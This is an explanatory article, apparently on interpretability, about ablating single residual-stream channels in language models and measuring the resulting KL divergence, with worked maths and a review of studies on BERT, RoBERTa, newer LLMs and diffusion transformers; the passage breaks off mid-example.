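# Single-channel ablation of the residual stream: what a small change in a language model's output shows

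## What does it mean to ablate one channel and measure the KL divergence?

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. In single-channel ablation, a researcher overwrites one of these numbers, lets the rest of the computation run as usual, and measures how much the model's prediction of the next word changes. The method belongs to interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. It resembles lesion studies in neuroscience, in which researchers infer what a brain region does from what goes wrong without it. For most of the numbers, the prediction barely changes. This result has several possible explanations besides the ones many readers infer, which are that the model is robust or that it stores its information redundantly. The first step in telling them apart is to establish exactly what the experiment removes and what it measures.

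### The residual stream and its channels

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers, a few dozen in a large model. The transformer starts with a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, for each token in the text. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running total is the token's residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Layers pass information to later layers through the stream, which does no processing itself.

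Each layer has two parts, and both add to the stream:

$$m_l = h_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{l-1})), \qquad h_l = m_l + \mathrm{FFN}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(m_l))$$

Here $h_l$ is the vector for one token after layer $l$. The attention part (Attn) also brings in information from the streams of earlier tokens, while the feed-forward part (FFN) works on each token separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full equations with all the matrices.

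A channel is one coordinate of this vector. Channel $i$ at layer $l$ is the number $h_{l,i}$, whose value varies from token to token. Small models have hundreds of channels and large ones thousands or more. Channels are different from neurons, a term Ferrando and colleagues reserve for the values inside the feed-forward part, after its non-linear step. A typical layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has channels. Elhage and colleagues point out that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its channels a hundred to one, so many signals have to share the same coordinates. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, and they saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this by reading a signal and adding its negative.

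The definition of a channel is less clear in some recent models. DeepSeek (2026) gives widths of 4,096 and 7,168 for the two models in its V4 series, but both keep four parallel streams per token, and each layer reads a learned mixture of the four. "Channel 17" could then mean coordinate 17 of one stream or of all four. The value disappears from what the next layer reads only if we ablate that coordinate in all four streams.

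### Normalisation and the output

Before a layer reads the stream, the model rescales it. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the channels and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta_i, \qquad \mu=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} h_j, \qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j}(h_j-\mu)^2}$$

The scale $\gamma_i$ and the shift $\beta_i$ are parameters that the model learns in training, one pair per channel. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the subtraction of the mean and got comparable results in less computing time:

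$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} h_j^2}}$$

Current models mostly use RMSNorm, as *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) notes.

In both formulas, each channel's output depends on the size of all the others. Suppose a researcher sets one of 4,096 channels to zero before an RMSNorm. If all channels had the same size, the outputs of the remaining ones grow by about 0.012 percent, which hardly matters. If the zeroed channel made up half of the sum of squares, the other outputs grow by 41 percent, and the measured effect combines the loss of one channel with the rescaling of the others.

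After the last layer the model normalises once more and turns the result into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the step as

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_L))$$

The matrix $W_U$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary and produces one score, or logit, per token. The softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the exponentials, giving positive numbers that add up to one.

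### The KL divergence

Ablation gives two such distributions for the same place in the text, one from the intact model and one from the damaged model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, condenses the difference between them into one number. For an original distribution $P$ and a changed distribution $Q$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{x} P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is in nats when computed with the natural logarithm. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the next tokens came from $P$, it can be thought of as how much more they would surprise someone who expected $Q$, on average, than someone who expected $P$.

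Take a vocabulary of three tokens with original probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and suppose that an ablation moves them to 0.65, 0.23 and 0.12. Then

$$0.70\ln\frac{0.70}{0.65}+0.20\ln\frac{0.20}{0.23}+0.10\ln\frac{0.10}{0.12}\approx 0.0519-0.0280-0.0182=0.0057$$

or about 0.006 nats. The leading token has lost five percentage points, which most people would notice in a weather forecast, and the KL is still tiny.

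KL divergence is not symmetric, but the direction makes almost no difference for small changes. In this example, the reverse direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$, gives 0.0059. The direction matters for large changes because the forward divergence grows without limit as the ablated model's probability approaches zero for a token to which the original model gave a high probability. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) uses the forward direction because it examines how a change disturbs the original model's decisions, and the same reason applies to ablation.

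In Felicio's measurements of 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models, the share of tokens at which the model's top choice changed was roughly proportional to the square root of the average KL, with a multiplier of 0.13 to 0.57 depending on the model and the text. An average of 0.006 nats would then correspond to a changed top choice at about 1 to 4 percent of tokens. Most of those perturbations affected the whole network, so this is only a guide for a single channel.

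### The measurement, step by step

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) scored single channels as follows, and later variants keep the same outline.

1. Run the intact model on a text and store its next-token distribution $p_t$ at every token $t$.
2. Run it again on the same text. Just after layer $l$, overwrite channel $i$ with a chosen value, for example zero, and let all later layers compute as usual. This gives new distributions $q_t$.
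3. Compute $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)$ at every token.
4. Average over all $T$ tokens of the corpus.
5. Repeat for every channel, and for every layer of interest.

The result for one channel at one layer is its single-channel KL:

$$K(l,i)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_t\,\|\,q_t^{(l,i)}\big)$$

Both runs must use the same text. If each version of the model generated its own continuation, the texts would soon differ, and the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of the ablation. The smaller DeepSeek-V4 model has 43 layers, so ablating every channel at every layer, one at a time, would take about 176,000 ablations, each over the whole corpus, even if its four streams were treated as one.

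Two teams can follow these steps on the same model and get different numbers because the steps don't specify the layer, the token positions or the replacement value. The layer matters because later layers can write to the channel again after an ablation at layer $l$. The token positions matter because attention in later layers reads the streams of earlier tokens. Overwriting the channel at every token damages a prediction through both the token's own stream and the information attention brings in from other tokens, while overwriting it only at the last token leaves the information from other tokens intact. A report also has to include the replacement value, since zero, the channel's average and a value from another text can do different amounts of damage.

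A channel can be overwritten before or after normalisation. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed a channel after normalisation by setting its $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ to zero, which leaves the normalised values of all other channels unchanged. In a model that normalises before each read, this changes only the copy that one part of a layer receives. The stream keeps the old value, and later layers can still use it. Overwriting the stream directly removes the value for all later layers too, but causes the rescaling described above. In a model with several streams, an ablation can also change how the streams are mixed, because the model computes the mixing weights from the streams themselves. *Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) applied the same procedure to whole streams of a 781-million-parameter model and froze those weights at their original values to prevent this.

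A report must also state the corpus and the direction of the KL divergence. The corpus can affect how to interpret the average KL. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, Felicio found that a few tokens account for most of the divergence, so the same average KL means fewer changed predictions there than on ordinary prose.

Numerical precision is also worth reporting when the effects are small. In bf16, a common 16-bit number format, the logits in Felicio's models could change only in steps of 0.0625 to 0.25. Rounding can erase an effect much smaller than one step at most tokens and enlarge it to a full step at a few. Truncating the vocabulary introduces comparatively little error. Felicio used the 64 most probable tokens and combined the rest, and the full calculation typically gave values only 0.3 percent higher.

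### Why researchers prefer KL to accuracy

In the three-token example, the leading token is still the most likely after the ablation, so a test that checks only whether the model's top answer is right would show no change.

Accuracy can miss even changes in a model's answers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with compressed versions of themselves on standard question sets. Accuracy usually differed by no more than 2 percent, yet 5 percent or more of the answers often switched between right and wrong, and in the worst case among the main comparisons 13.6 percent did. The switches ran in both directions and cancelled out. The original models were less certain of their wrong answers, so compression changed those more easily, and some became right. Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts real text, has the same weakness,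 because a lower probability on one token can offset a higher one on another. KL divergence does not cancel in this way because it is never negative at any position in the text. On the exam benchmark MMLU, its rank correlation with the share of switched answers was 0.98. The models date from 2023 and 2024, but the cancellation is arithmetic and does not depend on their age.

Dutta and colleagues distinguish accuracy and perplexity, which measure capability, from KL divergence, which measures distance from the original model. Distance is the relevant measure in an ablation study, because even if removing a channel made the model slightly better at arithmetic, the channel would still have been affecting its output.

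Accuracy can also be impractical to use, because it requires questions that the model can answer, and a small research model may have few. Peng and colleagues started with 21,919 factual prompts, found that their model knew the answer to 65 of them, and used KL instead because a criterion based on accuracy would have been unstable. Open-ended prompts have no single right answer to score. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) gives this reason for using the same token-averaged KL when ablating attention heads.

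KL divergence makes small effects look smaller than they would on a linear scale. Near zero, it grows with the square of the change in the logits, so halving the change cuts the KL to about a quarter. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to a closely related family of experiments, warns against measures that jump at a threshold and recommends including at least one that is continuous and roughly linear in the logits. KL is continuous, but it is not linear in the logits near zero.

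### What could lie behind a small value

Suppose a channel's KL comes out at 0.0001 nats. At least five different states of affairs would fit.

Later layers may not use the channel in any way that affects the output. Or the channel may carry a small signal found nowhere else in the stream, such as a slight adjustment to the probability of a comma in a list. Ablation would then destroy the signal completely but change the prediction only slightly.

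The channel may also hold a small part of a large signal that is spread over hundreds of others. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), halving thousands of dimensions of the stream at once, at one early layer, changed the output by about 0.047 nats, as much as completely scrambling the roughly four dimensions most closely tied to the prediction. No single dimension among the thousands accounts for much of that effect.

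Another possibility is that the stream also holds the same information elsewhere. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) describes a clear example in small two-layer transformers trained to sort numbers. The first attention layer writes its result into the stream, and the first feed-forward layer reads it and writes another result. From then on, the feed-forward output encodes everything in the attention output that is relevant to the model's decisions, so an experimenter can subtract the attention output from the stream.

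Finally, later layers may repair the loss. In the scrambling experiment on the four dimensions, the intervention turned that component of the stream by more than 90 degrees on average, but much of the deviation was gone near the output. The largest remaining deviation was about 30 degrees, in the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B. A large disturbance at the layer of the intervention can thus produce only a small KL at the output. More than one of these descriptions may fit the same channel, and the mix may differ between texts.

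"Distributed" and "redundant" are different claims, and much of the confusion over small values comes from treating them as the same. Information is distributed when many channels carry it together. It is redundant when the model can lose some of those channels and still use the information. Suppose 100 channels each contribute one unit to a total that a later layer reads. If that layer's response is proportional to the total, removing one channel removes 1 percent of the signal and removing fifty removes half, so the signal is distributed but not redundant. If the layer instead responds in full whenever the total exceeds 60, the channels hold the same values, but the model can lose 39 of them without any effect. The signal is then both distributed and redundant. If two channels each hold the whole signal and the later layer can use either, the signal is redundant but hardly distributed.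 In all three cases, ablating a single channel gives a KL divergence at or near zero.

The two claims are also hard to separate in practice. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained a probe, a separate classifier, to read a bracket-matching property from a 768-channel layer of the small language model Pythia-160M. It then deleted the directions that the probe relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. After 256 deletions, a third of the layer's width, accuracy had fallen from 98.5 to 42 percent, which was still above chance. The paper concludes that wide layers hold such information "far more redundantly" than narrow ones. That seems right about what a newly trained probe can read, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model's own later layers, which nobody retrained after each deletion, could have used the remaining information.

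## What happened when researchers ablated single channels?

Two papers from 2021 reported seemingly opposite results from single-channel ablations. In one, the channels with by far the largest values had almost no influence on some models' predictions. In the other, zeroing a single channel ruined a model's predictions. The two teams used different procedures, and a further test by one of them accounts for much of the difference.

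### Large values, little influence

Timkey and van Schijndel came to ablation from a different problem. Researchers often judge whether a model treats two words as related by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is a sum with one term per channel:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

A channel with very large values can therefore dominate the sum. To see how often this happens, they compared 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia in four models from 2018 and 2019: GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, each with 12 layers and 768 channels. If all channels contributed equally, each would supply about 0.13 percent of the average similarity. In GPT-2's last layer, three channels supplied 97 percent. A single channel supplied 88 percent in BERT's eleventh layer and 99.6 percent in XLNet's eleventh layer.

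In XLNet's last layer, one channel had an average value of 180, while the others averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. The square of 180 is 32,400, and the squares of the other 767 values add up to about 460, so any two tokens look nearly identical, whatever the other channels contain.

If cosine similarity were a good guide to what the model uses, the few channels that dominate it should also matter most for the model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by zeroing each channel in turn in each of the last four layers and averaging the resulting KL divergence over 10,000 predictions on Wikipedia text. They adapted this method from a 2018 study by Morcos and colleagues. GPT-2 and XLNet predicted the next token, while BERT and RoBERTa predicted hidden words, as in their training. In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dominant channels in the last layer hardly changed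 the predictions. The mismatch between a channel's effect on cosine similarity and its effect on predictions was milder in BERT, and a dominant channel often did have more influence than an ordinary one.

The paper's charts give each channel's share of the total KL over all 768 channels, not the KL itself. A share near zero means that the channel's KL was small compared with the total. Before calling the model robust, we would need to know how many nats of KL came from ablating an ordinary channel, which the charts don't show.

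The ablation also didn't remove all of a channel's effect. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed each channel only after normalisation, by which point a channel with huge values could already have shrunk all the others.

The averages may also have been low because of what the dominant channels contained. Their values depended heavily on whether the token was a full stop or the first in the text. Ablating a channel that mainly marks a few such tokens is unlikely to change an average over 10,000 predictions much.

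### One channel zeroed in every layer

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for channels with unusual parameters rather than unusual values. In BERT and its relatives, normalisation is the last step of each layer, so its output is the residual stream. The team searched for channels whose normalisation scale and shift were both at least three standard deviations from the average, at the same position in at least half of the layers, though they relaxed these limits for BERT-large and RoBERTa. Each of the six models had two or three such outlier channels.

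They then set the scale and the shift at that position to zero in all layers at once and measured the loss, the average of $-\ln p$ for the correct hidden word. For comparison, they did the same to ordinary channels.

| Model | Intact | One ordinary channel (average) | Most damaging channel | All outlier channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2.26 | 2.26 | 2.44 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 2.00 | 2.01 | 2.87 | 3.21 |
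| BERT-base | 2.30 | 2.31 | 3.33 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 2.28 | 2.29 | 3.22 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 1.93 | 1.95 | 3.21 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa | 1.99 | 2.03 | 5.23 | 7.85 |

Zeroing a single outlier channel had the largest effect in RoBERTa, where the loss rose by 3.24 nats. This increase means the probability of the correct word fell by a factor of about 26 (a geometric average), compared with a fall of about 4 percent for an ordinary channel. The paper's text gives the increase in loss from this one channel as almost fourfold, but in its table the loss rose to 2.6 times its original value, and the almost fourfold increase came from zeroing both outlier channels together. Differences of a few hundredths are probably not worth interpreting, since zeroing a random pair of ordinary channels in RoBERTa gave a loss of 2.00, lower than the average loss from zeroing one.

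The damage was visible in the models' output. RoBERTa was asked to fill in a hidden word in a passage that praised a film's blend of comedy, [hidden word] and horror. It chose "action" both when intact and when two random channels were removed, but "dinner" when the two outlier channels were removed.

The effect seems to depend on the large parameters sitting at the same position in layer after layer, since their size alone doesn't explain it. Zeroing the 12 largest scales anywhere in BERT-base, along with their shifts, raised the loss from 2.30 to 2.72. Zeroing the 12 largest shifts, along with their scales, raised it to 3.21. Removing channel 308 from all 12 layers changes the same number of parameters and raised it to 3.32. The gap was wider when twice as many parameters were zeroed, with a loss of 3.42 for the largest shifts and 4.53 for channels 308 and 381 together.

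Kovaleva and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT-base, training it further on a set of language tasks, and then zeroed its two outlier channels. The table gives the points lost on eight of these tasks. The sum column adds the losses from zeroing each channel alone, for comparison with the loss from zeroing both.

| Task | Intact score | Without 308 | Without 381 | Sum of the two | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
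| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 88.8 | 23.4 | 4.4 | 27.8 | 44.1 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 56.8 | 2.2 | 22.2 | 24.4 | 32.3 |
| MNLI (inference) | 84.1 | 2.2 | 13.7 | 15.9 | 27.9 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 92.5 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 20.8 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 89.8 | 1.0 | 10.8 | 11.8 | 13.0 |
| QNLI (question answering) | 90.6 | 1.9 | 7.3 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| RTE (inference, small set) | 61.7 | 7.2 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 10.0 |
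| MRPC (paraphrase) | 87.2 | 10.5 | 4.6 | 15.1 | 8.6 |

Removing channel 308 greatly reduced performance on sentence similarity, while removing channel 381 had little effect. The pattern was reversed for grammaticality, so testing only one of these tasks would give a misleading picture of how important each channel is. Removing an ordinary channel, or a random pair of them, made little difference on any task.

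The sentiment task is the most interesting for the question of redundancy, because removing either channel alone lowers accuracy only slightly, while removing both lowers it by five times the sum of the separate drops. One explanation is that each channel can partly stand in for the other. Another is that sentiment is an easy judgement with a wide margin, so a moderate disturbance leaves most answers correct and a larger one doesn't. Accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations, but the loss on hidden words has no such threshold. It rose by 1.02 for channel 308, by 0.14 for channel 381 and by 2.23 for both, nearly twice the sum. This is still weak evidence of spare copies, because KL grows with the square of the change, so two small, equal shifts of the logits in the same direction would also produce twice the sum.

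Zeroing the two channels before fine-tuning had a much smaller effect than zeroing them afterward. BERT lost between 0.7 and 2.9 points, depending on the task. It lost 1.7 on sentiment instead of 20.8, and 1.6 on sentence similarity instead of 44.1. The tasks evidently don't require these channels. But fine-tuning could have built a replacement for what they carried, so the result doesn't show that the original model held a second copy. Kovaleva and colleagues expected the model to recover because even a BERT that starts from random weights learns these tasks fairly well.

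Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues replicated the basic result in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*. They again found that zeroing 48 of BERT-base's 110 million parameters lowers its performance on MNLI by nearly 30 percent.

### One layer or all layers?

Both 2021 papers tested XLNet, so differences between models can't fully explain their conflicting results. Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed two of its channels in all layers, which raised the loss from 5.2 to 8.4. Timkey and van Schijndel found almost no effect when they zeroed its dominant channel in the last layer.

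The choice between KL and loss explains little of the gap between "almost nothing" and three nats. If real text followed the intact model's distribution exactly, the average rise in loss would equal the KL divergence. Real text follows it only approximately, but that mismatch is far too small to produce the gap.

The loss depends much more on the number of layers ablated. Kovaleva and colleagues repeated the joint ablation of channels 308 and 381 in only some of BERT-base's layers, and *BERT Busters* reports the losses below.

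| Layers in which both channels are zero | Loss | Increase over the intact model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | – |
| 1 | 2.33 | 0.03 |
| 12 | 2.40 | 0.10 |
| 11–12 | 2.67 | 0.37 |
| 9–12 | 2.81 | 0.51 |
| 7–12 | 2.87 | 0.57 |
| 1–12 | 4.53 | 2.23 |

Zeroing BERT's two most damaging channels in only the last layer did less than 5 percent of the damage of zeroing them in every layer. Zeroing them in only the first layer did just over 1 percent. If Kovaleva and colleagues had tested only those layers, they might have reported that BERT is robust.

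After a channel is zeroed in one layer, later layers write to it again, and in BERT the next normalisation also adds a shift. For channel 308 the shift is −1.325 in layer 1 and −0.678 in layer 2, both far larger in magnitude than for a typical channel, so removing the first still leaves the second. Zeroing the channel in every layer prevents this refilling, but the result then combines 12 interventions and does not show where in the network the channel mattered.

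Ablating a channel in the last layer has a different limitation, because it affects only the step that produces the logits. Earlier layers may have relied on the channel, for example to decide which tokens to attend to, but they have already run, so the ablation can't reveal this. The XLNet results are compatible on this reading, since a channel could be important in earlier layers and irrelevant at the end of the network.

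But nobody has confirmed this, because the two teams may have studied different channels. Timkey and van Schijndel chose the channels that dominated cosine similarity, while Kovaleva and colleagues chose the XLNet channels whose ablation did the most damage. A direct test would zero one XLNet channel in the last layer, then in each earlier layer, then in all layers at once.

GPT-2 is harder still to compare. Kovaleva and colleagues used a larger version, with 770 million parameters. Since GPT-2 normalises before each read, they zeroed the feed-forward weights that write to a channel. Attention and the starting vector could still write to it, so this was a milder ablation than the one they applied to BERT. Zeroing one channel raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.2. They attributed the small effect to the model's size, which might make it more robust. But despite its size, the model was not robust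 to losing six channels at once. Zeroing them multiplied the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by more than 300, a rise in loss of about 5.7 nats. If the single channel was the most damaging of the six, their separate effects would add up to at most about 1.2 nats.

### Newer language models

The exceptions persist in models larger and newer than BERT and GPT-2. In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) zeroed each channel of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, one at a time, in every layer after the input embedding. They tested the models on the 57 subjects of the exam benchmark MMLU, where the intact models answered 56.5 and 73.3 percent of the questions correctly. For each subject, they ranked the channels by how much damage zeroing them did, then averaged each channel's rank across subjects.

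| Rank of the channel | Gemma-2-2B, points lost | Qwen3-8B, points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.6 | 51.3 |
| 2 | 9.7 | 34.6 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

Without its most important channel, Qwen answered 22 percent of the questions correctly, slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Most channels had much smaller effects. When channels were removed from Gemma one at a time, about 12 of the 2,304 removals lowered the score by 4 points or more, and roughly 2,050 changed it by 2 points or less in either direction. About 900 removals left the score unchanged or raised it.

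The test is too coarse to show how flat the curve is beyond the top-ranked channels. Roh and colleagues used 50 questions per subject, so a single changed answer moves the score by 2 points, and ablating the channel at rank 100 lowered each model's score by about one answer. Choosing the most harmful ablation separately for each subject also inflates the drops at the top ranks, because with thousands of channels a few will look harmful by chance. Chance can't account for a drop of 51 points, but it may account for much of the difference between the drop at rank 100 and zero. Thousands of channels could have small, real effects that this experiment could not detect.

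Like Kovaleva and colleagues, they zeroed each channel throughout the network. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied the last layer of eight newer models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They picked out the channels that had extreme values on at least half of the inputs. Each model had between 4 and 38 of these channels, out of several thousand. Zeroing them as a group lowered the accuracy of next-word prediction from 49.4 to 30.2 percent in a StableLM model and from 49.9 to 32.2 percent in a Qwen model. In the Qwen model, the median surprisal of the correct word, $-\ln p$, rose from 1.4 to 3.2. Zeroing a random group of the same size never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percent in any model.

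Ablating channels near the output is therefore not always harmless. In most of these models, the outlier channels constantly pushed the output towards common words such as "the", and the other channels had to outweigh this push whenever a rarer word was right. Macocco and colleagues distinguish outlier channels from massive activations, which occur at particular tokens and affect the output indirectly, through attention. They ablated the outlier channels only as a group, so each channel's contribution is unknown.

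Two of the eight models, OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, resemble the GPT-2 and XLNet of 2021. Removing the outlier channels lowered OPT-13B's score by 0.2 points and Gemma-9B's by 0.4. In OPT-13B, the four channels had some of the most extreme values, but their contributions to the logit of the word they seemed to favour added up to almost nothing. A very large value can therefore reach the end of the network and have little net effect on the prediction. Size is also an unreliable guide to the importance of individual weights. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), zeroing a few already identified weights wrecked five models, while zeroing weights chosen only for their magnitude in five others had no measurable effect.

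### Image generators

The same contrast appears in diffusion transformers, which produce an image by gradually removing noise and, like language models, pass a vector for each token from layer to layer. In *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models, including three FLUX models and Qwen-Image. At every layer and denoising step, they ranked the channels by the absolute value of their average and zeroed either the top few or the same number from the bottom.

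Zeroing the top channels sharply reduced image quality and how well the images matched the prompt, while zeroing the bottom channels had little effect. In models that processed image tokens and prompt tokens separately, damaging the image tokens made the images look less natural, while damaging the prompt tokens mainly made them match the prompt less well.

The comparison exaggerates the contrast between important and ordinary channels. The bottom channels have the averages closest to zero, so zeroing them probably disturbs the model less than zeroing most other channels would. A random sample, or channels from the middle of the ranking, would have been a better control. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) partly addresses this problem. It found that disturbing channels outside the extreme group had a negligible effect on the images in models including Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux.

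The two studies differ on what the extreme channels do. In *Awakening Diffusion Transformers*, disrupting them blurred fine detail but barely changed the picture's content, whereas Turri and colleagues found that the content degraded too. Both found severe damage from a few channels and very little from the others they tested, so the disagreement doesn't affect the conclusion about how the damage is distributed across channels.

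### What an average over channels hides

Because the effects are so uneven, a single summary figure can be very misleading. In RoBERTa, ablating an ordinary channel raised the loss by 0.04 on average, while ablating the worst channel raised it by 3.24. Because the worst channel is only one of 768, it adds about 0.004 to the mean and does not change the median.

A mean can also overstate the effect of a typical channel. Suppose that two of 768 channels have a KL of 3 nats each and all the others have 0.0001. The mean is then 0.008 nats, about 80 times the typical value, and no channel is close to it. A useful report would give the whole sorted list for each layer, or at least the median, the upper percentiles, the maximum and the top few channels' share of the total.

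No study of a language model from 2025 or 2026 appears to have published such a list of single-channel KLs. Roh and colleagues tested every channel but measured accuracy. The closest KL results are for much larger units. *Stream Recursion Model (SRM)* (2026) reports the KL from replacing each of a language model's few dozen parallel streams with its average. The KL ranged from 0.009 to 0.091 nats, and the top nine streams accounted for about half of the total. This distribution is mildly skewed, with no stream close to zero. The curve for single channels is probably much steeper, since only about half a percent of Gemma's channels lowered the score by 4 points or more when ablated alone.

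## How small should the KL be if nothing is redundant?

Most single-channel effects measured so far were close to zero. We need to know how large the effects would be in a network with no spare copies before treating these small values as evidence of redundancy. A rough calculation gives a few thousandths of a nat, and in some cases far less.

### Why small changes have very small KLs

Take one token's residual stream vector $x$ at some layer and add a small change $v$ to it. The next-token distribution moves from $p$ to $q_v$. For small $v$, we can expand the KL divergence between them as a Taylor series:

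$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_v) = D(0) + g^\top v + \tfrac12\, v^\top H v + \text{terms of third order}$$

The first term is zero because $v=0$ changes nothing. The gradient $g$ is also zero, since the KL divergence is never negative and therefore has a minimum at $v=0$. The same result follows from direct calculation, as in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026):

$$g = -\sum_y p(y)\,\nabla \ln q_v(y)\Big|_{v=0} = -\sum_y \nabla q_v(y)\Big|_{v=0} = -\nabla \sum_y q_v(y)\Big|_{v=0} = 0$$

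The second step uses the fact that $q_v$ equals $p$ at $v=0$, and the last that probabilities always add up to one. Only the quadratic term is left:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\, v^\top H v, \qquad H=\sum_y p(y)\,\nabla \ln p(y)\,\nabla \ln p(y)^\top$$

The matrix $H$ is the Fisher information of the output with respect to the residual vector. Its diagonal entry $H_{ii}$ measures how sensitive the output is to channel $i$. It is the squared rate at which each possible next token's log-probability changes with the channel, averaged over the tokens and weighted by their probabilities. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) points out that $H$ is the exact second derivative of the KL at $v=0$, although it contains only first derivatives of the network.

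Equivalently, if the change in the stream shifts the logit of token $y$ by $\delta_y$, the KL is about half the variance of these shifts, again weighting each token by its probability. In the three-token example from the first section, this gives 0.0055 nats. The exact value is 0.0057.

The weighting also means that a small change in the logits produces less KL when the model is confident. With two possible tokens, the same small shift in the gap between their logits produces about 25 times less KL when the model gives one of them 99 percent than when it gives each 50 percent. A corpus full of easy predictions therefore lowers the average KL.

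The loss at a single token behaves differently from the KL because its gradient is usually not zero. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, disturbed the stream and compared the measured effects with the linear and quadratic terms of the expansion. The linear term accounted for nearly all of the predicted change in loss. The quadratic term was a strong predictor of the KL from the model's original prediction once the disturbance was large enough to measure. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) similarly found that the log-likelihood of an answer fell roughly in proportion to the size of the disturbance. A disturbance one tenth as large therefore has about a tenth of the effect on the log-likelihood but only a hundredth of the effect on the KL.

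### The formula for one channel

Zeroing channel $i$ changes the vector by $-x_i$ in that coordinate and leaves all the others alone. Mean ablation changes it by the distance to the channel's average, $\mu_i$. The formula then reduces to

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\text{zero}} \approx \tfrac12\, x_i^2\, H_{ii}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\text{mean}} \approx \tfrac12\, (x_i-\mu_i)^2\, H_{ii}$$

If a channel has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the sensitivity is the same at every token, the predicted KL is ten times as large under zero ablation as under mean ablation.

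In *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) used this expansion to choose which directions of the stream to delete when shrinking a model. They scored each direction by multiplying the mean square of the activations along it by the output's average sensitivity to it. To check the sensitivity estimate on Llama 3.2 3B, they held the size of the error fixed and varied only its direction. Directions with higher predicted damage generally produced higher KL, so $H$ helps predict the KL even when the size of the error is fixed.

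Their version makes two simplifications to keep the computation manageable. It ignores interactions between tokens, although these matter when an experimenter overwrites a channel at every token. It also uses one average $H$ for all tokens, which can badly underestimate the importance of a channel that is active only when the output is sensitive to it. Suppose $x_i^2$ is 100 and $H_{ii}$ is 0.02 at one token in a hundred, and both are zero elsewhere. The average KL is 0.01 nats, but using the separate averages gives 0.0001.

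By this formula, ablating a channel can give a small KL because the channel's values hardly differ from the replacement or because the output is insensitive to the channel. The KL can also be small when both the difference and the sensitivity are ordinary, because the model has thousands of channels.

Redundancy affects the formula through $H_{ii}$. If a later layer can use either of two copies of a signal and responds no more strongly to both than to one, a small change in one copy has no effect, so $H_{ii}$ is close to zero. But $H_{ii}$ is also close to zero for a channel that no later layer reads. The formula can therefore show that a channel's KL is small because of low sensitivity, but not why the sensitivity is low.

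### Equal shares among thousands of channels

Here is an invented example. A model has 4,096 channels, and removing the entire vector at one layer costs 8 nats in the quadratic approximation. Written out by channel, the approximation is

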